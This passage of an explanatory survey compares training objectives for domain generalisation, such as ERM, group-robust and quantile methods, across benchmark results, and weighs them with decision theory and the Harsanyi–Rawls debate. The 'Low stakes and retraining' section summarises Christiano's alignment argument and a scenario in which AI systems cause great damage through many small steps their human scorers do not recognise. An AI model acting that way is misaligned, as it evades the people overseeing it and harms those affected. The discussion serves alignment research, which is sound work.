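Sagawa and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in real networks trained to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. With ERM, a much stronger penalty on large weights raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.8% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to 37.8%. With group-robust training, the stronger penalty lowered average accuracy from 94.7% to 93.5% but raised worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to 86.7%. Under both methods, the setting with the higher average accuracy had the lower worst-group accuracy.

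The table gives test accuracies in per cent for this dataset and two others. The bird photographs are the ones with mismatched backgrounds from the first section. In MultiNLI, a language task, BERT, an early language model, classifies one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither.

| Dataset | Regularisation | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group-robust, average | Group-robust, worst group |
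|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Birds | strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Birds | early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | standard | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | strong penalty | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | early stopping | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | standard | 82.5 | 65.7 | 82.0 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | early stopping | 82.8 | 66.0 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

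With standard regularisation, ERM and group-robust training both fit at least 99% of the training examples in every group, so the low worst-group accuracy appears only on new examples. When stronger regularisation prevents this, ERM makes its errors in small groups, where they add least to the average loss. On the bird dataset with a strong penalty, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 35.7% even on the training data, compared with 97.5% for group-robust training.

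A small group has little weight in the average loss that ERM minimises. Blond men are the smallest group in CelebA, with 1,387 of 162,770 training examples. If the worst group is that size, the 49-point difference in its accuracy between the two methods under the strong penalty changes average accuracy by about 0.4 points.

In MultiNLI, the people who wrote the sentences tended to use words such as "never" and "nothing" in contradictions, and a network can learn to treat these words as a sign of contradiction. Group-robust training with early stopping raised worst-group accuracy by almost 12 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points. The strong penalty, which worked well for images, did not help BERT, so a developer can't assume that the regularisation that suits one type of network will suit another.

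### When the test domain is outside the training range

Group-robust training helps much less when the test domain is not a mixture of the training domains. In 2022, Eastwood and colleagues tested it on a version of ColoredMNIST with two training domains. A red digit had an 80% chance of being below 5 in one training domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain. The digit's shape gave the right label 75% of the time in all three domains. Every method started from a network already trained with ERM.

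| Method | Accuracy in the test domain |
|---|---|
| ERM | 27.9% |
| Group-robust training | 29.0% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 69.7% |
| Penalty on the variance of risks | 71.6% |
| Quantile risk minimisation | 71.4% |
| ERM on digits without colour | 72.1% |

Comparing two simple rules shows why group-robust training fails. A rule based on colour has errors of 0.1 and 0.2 in the two training domains, while a rule based on shape has an error of 0.25 in both. The colour rule has the lower average and maximum errors, so ERM and min-max training both select it, but its error in the test domain is 0.9. The only warning in the training errors is that the colour rule's error differs between the two domains. The simple version of the quantile objective penalises this difference and selects the shape rule once α exceeds about 0.92.

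The choice of groups matters as much as the method. If we instead divide the same training images into four groups by colour and label, the test domain is a mixture of these groups in new proportions. The colour rule has error 1 in two of the groups and the shape rule has error 0.25 in all four, so min-max training would prefer shape. Sagawa and colleagues formed their groups this way, by crossing the label with the feature they expected to mislead the network. This requires knowing the misleading feature in advance.

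The high accuracies of the variance penalty and the quantile method also depend on how they are trained. From random initial weights, they reached only 55.2% and 53.4%. In *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, Zheng and Teng (2026) ran both methods with the same proportions of colour and label, and neither did better than ERM. They also used a second training set where colour matched the label 90% of the time in one domain and 50% in the other. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and the mean covers the two training domains and the unseen one.

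| Method | Training on 90% and 80%: mean | Unseen domain | Training on 90% and 50%: mean | Unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7 | 28.3 | 64.0 | 49.5 |
| Variance penalty | 64.0 | 28.0 | 63.7 | 49.4 |
| Quantile method | 63.6 | 27.8 | 63.1 | 48.3 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 60.8 | 15.2 | 62.1 | 57.4 |
| Partial invariance | 60.6 | 18.4 | 63.3 | 58.5 |

For ERM, the second training set raised accuracy in the unseen domain by 21 points but left mean accuracy almost unchanged, because accuracy in the first training domain fell. Within the second set, ranking methods by mean accuracy also gives the wrong order for worst-case accuracy. ERM's mean is 0.7 points higher than that of partial invariance, a relative of invariant risk minimisation, but its accuracy is 9 points lower in the unseen domain, which is the worst domain for both methods.

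Zheng and Teng attribute the improvement to the larger difference between the training domains. Their supporting theorem cannot be right as stated, because it limits the share of domains on which any predictor in the class, even one that is always wrong, can be far from the correct rule. A simpler explanation is that colour is right less often than shape over the second pair of domains, so pooling favours shape. Colour is right 70% of the time over that pair, but 85% of the time over the first pair, where it is right more often than shape. If this explanation is correct, a large difference between domains helps ERM only if it makes the misleading feature less reliable on average.

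### Results on many test domains

The coloured-digits dataset has one test domain, so it cannot show how risk varies across future domains. Eastwood and colleagues therefore also used two datasets with many test domains. On one of these, iWildCam, they computed the average loss on each of the 48 test cameras. This loss can exceed 1.

| Method | Mean | Median | 0.9-quantile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
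| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group-robust training | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile method, α = 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| Quantile method, α = 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.68 | 2.35 | 5.45 |
| Quantile method, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile method, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Compared with ERM, group-robust training more than doubled the loss at the median camera and also had a higher maximum loss. This may be because it concentrated on a few cameras whose pictures are hard for any network. The quantile method at α = 0.99 had a mean loss a quarter lower than ERM's and a maximum a third lower.

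These results are not enough to conclude that training for the tail is also the best way to lower the average. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the 48 test cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, or may be harder than the training cameras by design. The maximum is the result at a single camera, and it varies erratically as α changes. For example, at α = 0.75 the method has a lower mean than ERM but a higher maximum.

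The second dataset, OGB-MolPCBA, covers molecular properties and has 43,793 test domains. ERM had a mean loss of 0.051 and a maximum of 16.04. The quantile method at α = 0.99 had a mean of 0.053 and a maximum of 7.16, so it more than halved the maximum while raising the mean by 4%. (The published table repeats the iWildCam quantiles in its rows for group-robust training and invariant risk minimisation, so those two methods cannot be compared here.) The improvement was much smaller at the 0.99-quantile, which more than 400 domains exceed and which fell only from 0.49 to 0.46. A domain contains 3.6 molecules on average, so one very bad prediction can determine the maximum, and new molecules from the same domains might give quite different maxima.

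### DomainBed and average accuracy

Most comparisons of methods use far fewer domains. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced the DomainBed test suite because researchers had been tuning and testing their methods in different ways. For each dataset, DomainBed holds out each domain in turn, trains on the others, measures accuracy on the held-out domain and averages the results. It tries each method with 20 random settings of its hyperparameters, which are choices, such as learning rate, that are made before training. Researchers usually keep the setting with the highest accuracy on examples set aside from the training domains.

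Under equal conditions, no method beat ERM by a significant margin. When Eastwood and colleagues compared methods on five of the datasets, ERM had an average accuracy of 63.3%. The best method, CORAL, which makes the network's features vary in similar ways across domains, averaged 64.6%, and the quantile method averaged 64.1%. Group-robust training, invariant risk minimisation and the variance penalty averaged about 61% or 62%. Most of their shortfall comes from the DomainNet dataset, where they scored 33% or 34% and ERM scored 41%. Without DomainNet, group-robust training averages 67.6%, invariant risk minimisation 68.5% and the variance penalty 69.0%, compared with 68.9% for ERM.

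Li and colleagues attribute the near-tie to the complexity of the trained networks. They trained small networks with eight of the methods, using five random settings for each, and measured each network's complexity from its weights. Accuracy on unseen domains was more closely related to complexity than to the method. They saved an ERM network every 300 steps during training, and these snapshots covered a similar range of accuracy to the other methods, about 6 points on PACS. If they are right, many specialised methods work mainly as indirect ways to regularise ERM, and 20 random settings are too few to find the best version of each.

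Two methods can have nearly the same average accuracy but differ greatly on single domains. *Barycentric-alignment and reconstruction loss minimization for domain generalization* (2021) gives ERM's accuracy on the four cameras in Terra Incognita as 56.9%, 49.8%, 42.1% and 35.7%, an average of 46.1%. Li and colleagues' linear classifiers had a lower average, 45.4%, but reached 39.9% on their worst camera. ERM was therefore better on average but worse on the worst camera, though the 35.7% figure has an uncertainty of 3.9 points, so the reversal may be chance.

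Four to six domains are too few to measure the tail of the error distribution. Even if the domains were drawn at random, the chance of including at least one from the worst tenth would be 34% with four domains and 47% with six. A low worst-domain error would often mean only that the test had missed the bad domains. Each held-out domain also has its own predictor, so the lowest accuracy across domains is not the worst-case accuracy of any single predictor.

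### Adding the gap to the worst error

Hwang, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization*, propose to replace the average with a score for the worst domain. For N held-out domains, it is

worst error + (worst error − best error)/(N − 2).

The second term is there because the worst error alone can be misleading, as it was with the coloured digits. If colour is right 90%, 85% and 80% of the time in three domains, and shape is right 75% of the time in each, the colour rule has a lower worst error than the shape rule (0.20 compared with 0.25) but a higher score (0.30 compared with 0.25).

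To justify the formula, Hwang and colleagues assume that the worst observed error is below the true worst by at most 1/N of the range of errors, and that the best observed error is above the true best by at most the same amount. The score is then an upper bound on the worst-case risk of a fixed predictor. Randomly drawn domains may not satisfy this assumption. Even if errors are spread evenly over their range, four random domains all miss the top quarter of it 32% of the time. A predictor that fails at one hospital in a thousand would violate the assumption in almost every sample.

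They tested the score on coloured digits with 101 domains, ranging from colour that always matches the label to colour that never does. This let them calculate the true worst-case error of 14 methods, each trained on a small selection of the domains. In 36 runs, choosing by the average found the method with the lowest worst-case error 9 times, and choosing by the new score found it 25 times. This comparison makes the new score look better than it is, since group-robust training was the best method in 28 of the runs, and always choosing it would have done better than using either score. The new score's success also fits the earlier explanation. The training domains included some where colour was a reliable guide to the wrong label, so the test domains were close to mixtures of the training domains.

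The advantage is smaller on more realistic images. Hwang and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, to PACS and VLCS, which gave 64 domains in each. They measured how well each score ranked the methods, using a correlation that equals 1 for a perfect ranking. Over 12 runs, the mean correlation was 0.71 for the new score and 0.64 for the average. On PACS, removing one style from the available domains lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.48 for the new score and from 0.69 to 0.37 for the average. Both scores therefore rank methods less well when the developer has no example of a style that the predictor will be used on.

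The gap term also penalises a predictor for improving on its best domain. For example, the PACS classifiers of Li and colleagues were more accurate on all four styles when tuned on held-out domains than when tuned on held-out examples, but their score was worse (0.82 compared with 0.78, where lower is better). The score was worse because accuracy on photographs rose by 8 points while accuracy on sketches hardly changed. Reporting the error on every domain avoids this problem and requires only a few more numbers.

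### Strongly tuned ERM and large pretrained networks

Better pretraining and tuning have raised average accuracy far more than changes of objective. In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) tuned parts of ERM that earlier comparisons had left fixed. They trained longer, used the validation data for a final round of training, started from better weights and averaged the weights over the course of training. With a standard network, average accuracy over five DomainBed datasets rose from 64.2% to 68.9%, just above the best earlier method's 68.1%. With a larger network pretrained on 142 million images, it reached 78.6%.

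These gains in average accuracy may not extend to the worst domain. When Zheng and Teng ran ERM++ on coloured digits, it did no better than plain ERM. With the second training set, ERM++ had a mean accuracy of 64.1% and an accuracy of 49.3% in the unseen domain, compared with 64.0% and 49.5% for ERM. The obstacle is a misleading feature, which longer training on the same data does not remove.

Pretraining also makes it less clear which domains are unseen. Teterwak and colleagues searched for DomainBed images in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images that is typical of pretraining data. They found near-exact copies of 8% of the sampled images from Office-Home, 9% from PACS and 7.5% from DomainNet, but none from Terra Incognita or VLCS. A network pretrained on such a collection may already have been trained on the sketches that DomainBed holds out.

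In a later paper, *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) separated the test images that pretraining had covered well from those it had not. They used CLIP, a type of network that learns to match images with captions, and measured how closely it matched each test image to the name of its correct class before any further training. They removed the closest matches, which often had the class name written in the picture, and the poorest, which often had wrong labels, then divided the rest into these two groups. The best single method was CLIPood, which keeps the trained network close to its pretrained state.

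| Method | All images | Well matched | Poorly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that includes the test domain | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

CLIPood improved on ERM in both groups, so here a higher average came with higher accuracy on the harder images. But the gap between the groups grew from 24 to almost 28 points. Some gap was guaranteed, because the researchers divided the groups where accuracy begins to rise. Comparing methods within a group avoids this problem.

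On Terra Incognita, CLIPood raised average accuracy from 39.0% to 58.5%, but accuracy on poorly matched images rose only from 16.5% to 19.9%. Most of these images are not inherently too hard to classify, since training that included images from the test cameras reached 83.2% accuracy on them. Another method, VL2V-SD, raised average accuracy to 44.4% but lowered accuracy on the poorly matched images to 15.9%. Choosing it over ERM for its higher average would therefore have slightly reduced accuracy on those images.

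### An experiment that would decide the question

None of these datasets can show whether minimising average error is enough to keep error low on the worst domains. DomainBed has too few domains, iWildCam has only 48 test cameras, and OGB-MolPCBA has too few molecules in each domain. A decisive experiment needs many domains, drawn at random from a complete list, with many examples in each.

Suppose researchers draw 600 hospitals at random from a national list and collect 1,000 labelled patients from each. They train on 200 hospitals, tune on 100 and test on the remaining 300. The worst tenth of the test set is then 30 hospitals, and the error measured at each has a standard deviation of at most 0.016 from sampling patients.

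The researchers start from one pretrained network and train it with ERM, group-robust training and the quantile method, trying the same number of settings for each. For each method they keep two settings, the one with the lowest average error on the tuning hospitals and the one with the lowest average error on the worst tenth of those hospitals (the tail average), which gives six predictors. The two ERM predictors test Li and colleagues' claim that a single regularisation strength is enough in practice. The claim holds if the predictor tuned for the average has nearly the same tail average on the test hospitals as the one tuned for the tail. The other four predictors test whether the training objective still matters after each method has been tuned.

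The researchers should decide beforehand how large a difference in mean error matters. If the difference between two predictors' errors has a standard deviation of 0.1 across hospitals, its mean over 30 hospitals has a standard error of about 0.018, so a difference of less than about 0.04 would be hard to detect in one run. They should also repeat the whole experiment with new draws of the training hospitals, in case the first draw was unlucky.

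A second test set should come from outside the list, for example from rural clinics or another country. On the random test hospitals, the methods may well perform alike, as they do on DomainBed. The results on coloured digits suggest that ERM and group-robust training could both fail at the outside clinics if a feature that helps at every listed hospital is misleading there. If the quantile method or an invariance penalty kept its accuracy there, after the same tuning on the same 100 hospitals, that would be the first good evidence that the result on coloured digits extends to real domains.

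## Which objective fits which decision

Even a clear result from such an experiment would not make one objective right for every developer, because predictors are used in different settings, where errors do different amounts of harm. People who agree about a predictor's error rates can still disagree about whether future domains will resemble the training domains, whether losses in different domains can be added together, what determines the next domain, and who should bear the errors. Evidence can settle much of this, but the last question is partly one of values.

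### Do future domains resemble the training domains?

Suppose a vendor of a diagnostic tool draws hospitals at random from a national list, trains on some, tests on the others and sells to hospitals on that list. The errors at the test hospitals then give valid bounds on the average error and on the error at most hospitals. Now suppose a rival trains and tests in rich cities but sells to rural clinics. The city results may mislead the rival whichever measure it uses, because they leave out the clinics.

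Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu set out to solve the Harvard–Stanford problem, in which a predictor's error can rise when a different institution uses it, even if both institutions are rich. This does no immediate harm while each institution uses its own predictor, but a rural clinic has too little data to train its own.

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu's relaxed guarantee allows the tool to fail at a small share of the training hospitals. They describe this as greater optimism, and it makes sense if those hospitals are anomalies. But if 2 of 100 training hospitals are small and remote, a 2% allowance lets the tool fail at the two hospitals most like rural clinics.

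Testing a finished tool at the clinics takes much less data than training one on them. The rival could run the held-out test on 59 clinics drawn at random from a list of rural clinics. The clinics would then have their own meta-distribution, which the rival could average over. So the worst-case objective is most useful to a developer who has to finalise the predictor before anyone can test it where it will be used.

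### Choosing without probabilities

Suppose the rival has to choose between predictors A and B before any such test. A has error 0.3 at every clinic, while B has error 0.5 at an unknown share p of clinics and no errors at the rest. If the rival knew p, the standard advice would be to maximise expected utility, which here means choosing the predictor with the lower average error. That predictor is B whenever p is below 0.6.

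*The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four criteria for choosing without probabilities:

- Laplace's principle treats all the possibilities as equally likely.
- Maximin, named after the statistician Abraham Wald, selects the option with the best worst outcome.
- Minimax regret, from the statistician Leonard Savage, measures how much worse each option is than the best option for the situation, and selects the one whose largest shortfall is smallest.
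- Hurwicz's criterion takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst outcomes.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler later proposed a rule for people who can narrow the probabilities down to a set of distributions but not to a single one. The rule is to find each option's highest expected loss over the set and choose the option for which that loss is lowest.

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
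|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, p = 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.25 | B |
| Wald's maximin | 0.30 | 0.50 | A |
| Savage's minimax regret | 0.30 | 0.20 | B |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | 0.30 | 0.25 | B |
| Gilboa and Schmeidler, p from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.35 | A |

Wald's and Savage's rules disagree here because A also makes errors. Where B fails, choosing B over A adds only 0.2 to the error, since A already has an error of 0.3 there. Where B works, choosing A over B adds 0.3.

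Some of these choices are fragile. Under Laplace's principle, the choice depends on how the vendor divides up the possibilities. If the vendor splits the clinics where B fails into three types by cause of failure, p becomes 0.75 and the choice becomes A. Under Savage's rule, adding an option that nobody would pick can change the choice. Suppose a third predictor has error 0.6 where B works and 0.1 where B fails. Its largest regret is 0.6, B's rises to 0.4 and A's stays at 0.3, so the choice switches from B to A.

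Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule includes both main objectives as special cases. If the set contains a single value of p, the rule is expected utility, and if it contains every value from 0 to 1, the rule is maximin. The tail average lies in between, because its set allows only limited changes to the probabilities.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, objects to maximin with the example of someone in New York who must choose between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires taking the New York job, no matter how unlikely a crash is or how much better the Chicago job is. By the same reasoning, the vendor would have to choose A even if B failed at only one clinic in a million. Harsanyi argues that maximin leads to sensible decisions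 only where maximising expected utility would lead to nearly the same ones. According to him, maximin was the prevailing view from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s and lost support because it led to such unacceptable decisions.

A traveller can look up how often planes crash, but the vendor has no comparable record for B. A follower of expected utility would tell the vendor to use a best guess for p, but the choice then depends on whether that guess is 0.5 or 0.7. If the vendor uses a set of probabilities instead, how cautious the choice is depends on the data. With no clinics tested, p could be anything from 0 to 1, and the rule selects A. If B then works at 59 randomly chosen clinics, p is at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. B's highest expected error over that set is 0.025, so the rule selects B. This answers most of Harsanyi's objection, although the vendor must still use judgement to choose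 the confidence level.

### Do losses add up?

The average risk gives an error the same weight however many other errors occur in the same domain. This is reasonable for an ecologist who wants a total count of deer across many cameras. It is less reasonable for a hospital where enough wrong diagnoses would make staff stop using the tool or a regulator intervene.

Suppose each hospital where the error exceeds 0.4 costs an extra c, in units where 1 is the cost of misdiagnosing every patient at a hospital. With B failing at half of the hospitals, the expected costs are

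A: 0.30, B: 0.25 + 0.5c.

A is better once c exceeds 0.1. Averaging the right cost can therefore favour the more robust predictor without any worst-case rule.

A predictor's expected cost here is its average risk plus c times the share of hospitals with error above 0.4, so a developer who minimises it needs to control both. If the average risk is μ, that share is at most 2.5μ by Markov's inequality. The expected cost is then at most μ(1 + 2.5c), which is 0.175 for μ = 0.05 and c = 1. Ordinary ERM does not minimise this cost, because the extra charge depends on the error of a whole hospital.

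The threshold for c rises quickly as failures become rarer. If B fails at a fraction p of the hospitals, its expected loss is p(0.5 + c), so A is better when c exceeds 0.3/p − 0.5.

| Share of hospitals where B fails | A is better when c exceeds |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 2.5 |
| 5% | 5.5 |
| 1% | 29.5 |
| 0.1% | 299.5 |

Reports on earlier failures can give a rough value for c, and tests on held-out hospitals give a limit on p. If a test on 59 hospitals finds no failures, p could still be 5%, which is too high to justify choosing B if c is 10. Justifying that choice would take 104 hospitals without a failure.

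The way harm depends on error also determines which score to use for the tail. If a hospital abandons the tool at an error of 0.4 and nothing worse can happen, a bound that holds on most domains suits the decision, because only the share of failing hospitals matters. If the harm keeps growing as the error rises, the tail average is a better score, because a quantile doesn't measure how bad the worst hospitals are. If a single failure anywhere would end the programme, the total harm is no longer the sum of the harms at each hospital, and the developer needs the chance of at least one failure across all the planned installations.

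### Low stakes and retraining

Average error is a more suitable objective when a developer can correct mistakes as they appear. Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, uses this idea to isolate one part of AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend). He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

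His formal goal is for the system's total utility to fall short of an aligned system's by at most a constant times

ρk√T,

where ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k is the number of decisions made before retraining takes effect, and T is the total number of decisions. The shortfall per decision is then of order ρk/√T, which tends to zero as T grows. With ρ = 1, k = 100 and a million decisions it is 0.1, ignoring the constant. If a single decision can do 10,000 times as much damage, the figure is 1,000, and the bound is useless for any realistic T.

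The argument splits the total shortfall into one term per decision. Each term compares the system's decision with the one an aligned system would have made, assuming aligned decisions from then on. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, keeps the sum of these terms over T decisions to order √T when the loss is convex. This bound holds even if the inputs change over time, because the system keeps learning from the cases that arise. On this view, average performance is enough even when future domains differ from past ones, provided no small number of decisions can do serious damage.

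Neural networks do not have convex losses, so Christiano offers a heuristic argument for them instead of a proof. He also concedes that nobody can compute the true utility of each decision, since some consequences take years to appear. In medicine, for example, a tool cannot learn from a missed diagnosis until someone discovers the mistake.

Small decisions can also add up to a disaster. Christiano himself describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still do great damage there if humans did not understand the steps. Retraining would not help, because the people who score the decisions would not recognise the harm. The bound also compares the system with the best model that training could find, which may be worse than the doctors the system replaces.

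For a diagnostic tool, the choice between average-case and worst-case error depends on how long a failure takes to detect, how many patients the tool diagnoses in the meantime, and whether doctors can reverse the harm. A wrong referral to a specialist may waste an afternoon, but a missed cancer may be fatal. Retraining the tool on misdiagnoses at a new clinic protects later patients but not the first ones. The average error over all patients can therefore be low even if the error among the first patients is high.

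### Chance, opponents and users who can decline

An average over Q assumes that nobody picks the next domain to exploit the predictor's weaknesses. Spam filtering violates this assumption because senders can switch to whatever type of message gets through. Suppose two filters have the same error rates as A and B, with message types in place of hospitals. If opponents choose a share *a* of the types and the rest are drawn evenly at random, B's average error is 0.25 + 0.25*a*, which exceeds A's 0.30 once *a* is above one fifth. The developer can look for opponents by checking whether message types with high error become more common after the filter goes into use.

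Hospitals, by contrast, may be able to decline a tool that does not work for them. Suppose their current practice has an error of 0.35, and each hospital tries B on ten patients whose diagnoses it already knows. Where B fails, it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so almost every such hospital finds out and returns to its current practice. The average error is then about 0.175, and the highest is about 0.35. If the vendor offers both predictors, hospitals where B fails can use A instead, which lowers the average to about 0.15 and the highest to about 0.30. Both figures are at least as good as those for either predictor alone.

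Real differences in error are usually smaller and take more patients to detect. A clinic also loses this protection if it has no labelled patients or no acceptable alternative, which is likely for rural clinics. If every rural clinic sensibly declines the tool, it causes no harm there but gives the clinics none of the benefit it was built to provide.

### Leaving the choice to the operator

*Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* (Singh, Chau and colleagues, 2024) also gives the choice to the people who use the predictor. The engineer who trains a model and the doctor who uses it often work for different institutions, so the engineer has to guess how cautious the doctor wants to be. The paper proposes a single predictor f(x, λ) and lets the doctor set λ at deployment. For each λ, training aims for a low average risk over the worst fraction 1 − λ of the training domains. This is the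 average risk over all the training domains at λ = 0 and the highest risk on any of them at λ = 1.

Training has to improve many objectives at once, one for each setting of the dial. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Find the weighting of the settings for which the weighted average of their gradients is shortest. (The search covers Beta distributions, a two-parameter family on the interval from 0 to 1.)
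2. Draw settings from this distribution and average their gradients.
3. Adjust the network's parameters by a small step against this average.

If a step in this direction made some setting worse, giving that setting more weight would have produced a shorter average, but the weights were already chosen to make the average as short as possible. So with exact gradients, a small enough step improves every setting, until no step can improve one without harming another. In practice the guarantee is approximate, because the algorithm samples the settings and searches only one family of distributions. Weighting all settings equally would be simpler, but Singh and colleagues reject it because doing so means adopting a definite belief about what doctors want.

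They also state a bound on how far the trained predictor falls short of the best one at the doctor's setting. The bound has no term for the complexity of the predictor class, so it cannot hold for a class that can memorise its training data. It also assumes the objective is linear in the domain risks, which the tail average is not.

The experiments measure maximum regret, which is the largest gap, across all dial settings, between a predictor's score and the score of one trained for that setting. In a simulation with 250 training domains, it was 0.87 for the new method, 2.01 for worst-case training and 6.18 for average-case training. On hourly bicycle rental data, with training on the four seasons of one year and testing on those of the next, the figures were 0.42, 0.66 and 4.81, in the same order. With four domains, however, every setting above 0.75 gives the same objective, because the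 worst quarter is a single season.

Singh and colleagues also used coloured digits with ten training domains. Red strongly indicated a low digit in seven of them and almost always indicated a high digit in one. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Colour as in most training domains | Colour uninformative | Colour reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 96.1 | 59.2 | 28.3 |
| Group-robust training | 54.1 | 64.5 | 75.5 |
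| Invariant risk minimisation | 72.0 | 69.7 | 67.7 |
| Imprecise learning | 95.8 | 69.5 | 70.3 |

The last row combines different settings of the dial, with λ = 0 for the first column and λ near 1 for the others, so it doesn't show that any one setting is the best compromise. An operator who knows which kind of domain to expect could do about as well by switching between separately trained predictors. Using ERM in the first column and invariant risk minimisation in the others gives 96.1, 69.7 and 67.7. The dial is mainly useful because it avoids training and storing several networks. It may also share information between settings, which Singh and colleagues suggest is why, on the bicycle data, their method beat predictors trained for a single high setting.

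The adjustable objective covers only mixtures of the training domains. When colour predicted the label well in both training domains but was misleading in the test domain, its test accuracy was 28.4%, about the same as for empirical risk minimisation. Adding a penalty on the variance of the risks across training domains raised accuracy to 71.4%. No setting of the original objective would have protected against this shift, so an engineer still has to decide in advance which kinds of shift to prepare for.

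Doctors may also find it hard to express their caution as a number, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. A doctor with labelled data from some patients could instead try several settings of the dial and keep the most accurate one. The dial would then adapt the predictor to one hospital, whatever the doctor's attitude to risk.

Singh and colleagues use a set of distributions instead of a meta-distribution, partly because of an argument by the statistician Peter Walley. If someone assigns probabilities to the possible distributions and acts on them consistently, the set collapses into a single distribution, and assuming a meta-distribution amounts to assuming that training and future data come from the same source. This holds for the average risk, which depends only on the mixture of the domains, but not for quantiles. For example, an error of 0.25 at every hospital gives the same error on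 the mixture as an error of 1 at a quarter of the hospitals and 0 at the rest, but the 0.9-quantile is 0.25 in the first case and 1 in the second. The dial also needs its own baseline distribution, since the tail average weights every training domain equally before it selects the worst.

### Who should bear the errors?

B has a lower average error, but it does worse for patients at the hospitals where it fails. Whether this is unfair depends partly on what the domains are. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that Q could describe either different hospitals or possible changes to one hospital's setup. If B has good and bad months at every hospital, patients at all of them share its errors, but if it always fails at the same hospitals, the patients there bear all of them.

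The philosopher John Rawls proposed judging a society's institutions as if we did not know our own place in it. He argued that people in this position would use maximin, choosing the institutions that are best for the worst-off. Harsanyi had earlier used a similar thought experiment with expected utility. A patient who is equally likely to be at any hospital has a 25% chance of a wrong diagnosis with B and 30% with A, so a patient maximising expected utility would choose B if every wrong diagnosis is equally bad. A patient using maximin would choose A, because its error rate at its worst hospital is lower.

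Harsanyi also objects to giving the worst-off absolute priority. In his example, two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic to treat one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer with the drug. Maximin gives the drug to the cancer patient, although the healthier patient would gain far more from it.

Min-max training can make the same mistake. Suppose one hospital's records are so poor that no predictor can have an error below 0.45 there, while training could reduce the error at another from 0.40 to its minimum of 0.10. If only one improvement is possible, min-max training lowers the first hospital's error from 0.46 to 0.45, because that hospital has the highest error. Minimising the highest regret, where a hospital's regret is its error above the lowest attainable there, leads to the improvement at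 the second hospital instead. This leaves a highest regret of 0.01, compared with 0.30 if the first hospital's error is lowered.

Rawls replied that the doctor's choice was too small a case. Harsanyi quotes him as saying that "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle", and answers that the example works equally well for a health service dividing its staff between hundreds of thousands of patients. Harsanyi also asks at what number of people the principles of morality are supposed to change. A national diagnostic tool is close to the health service example, so Rawls's reply gives little support for applying maximin to it.

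In his reply, *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) also distinguishes maximin as a principle of fairness from maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty. He calls them "two very different things" and wants to defend the principle of fairness independently. A developer may likewise choose A because nobody knows where B will fail, or because it seems wrong to give some hospitals an error of 0.5 so that others can have none. Learning that p is small weakens the argument from uncertainty but not the argument from fairness, which applies even when the developer knows every hospital where B fails.

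Harsanyi accepts maximin as an approximation in practical work such as setting tax rates, because it requires fewer detailed comparisons between people. The highest error over a list of hospitals has a similar advantage, since nobody has to decide how much weight to give each hospital.

Evidence can narrow the disagreement about fairness without ending it. Records of where the errors occur would show whether the failing hospitals serve patients who already receive worse care. Training a separate predictor on data from a failing hospital would show whether a lower error is attainable there. If it is, that hospital can use its own predictor without raising the error at other hospitals.
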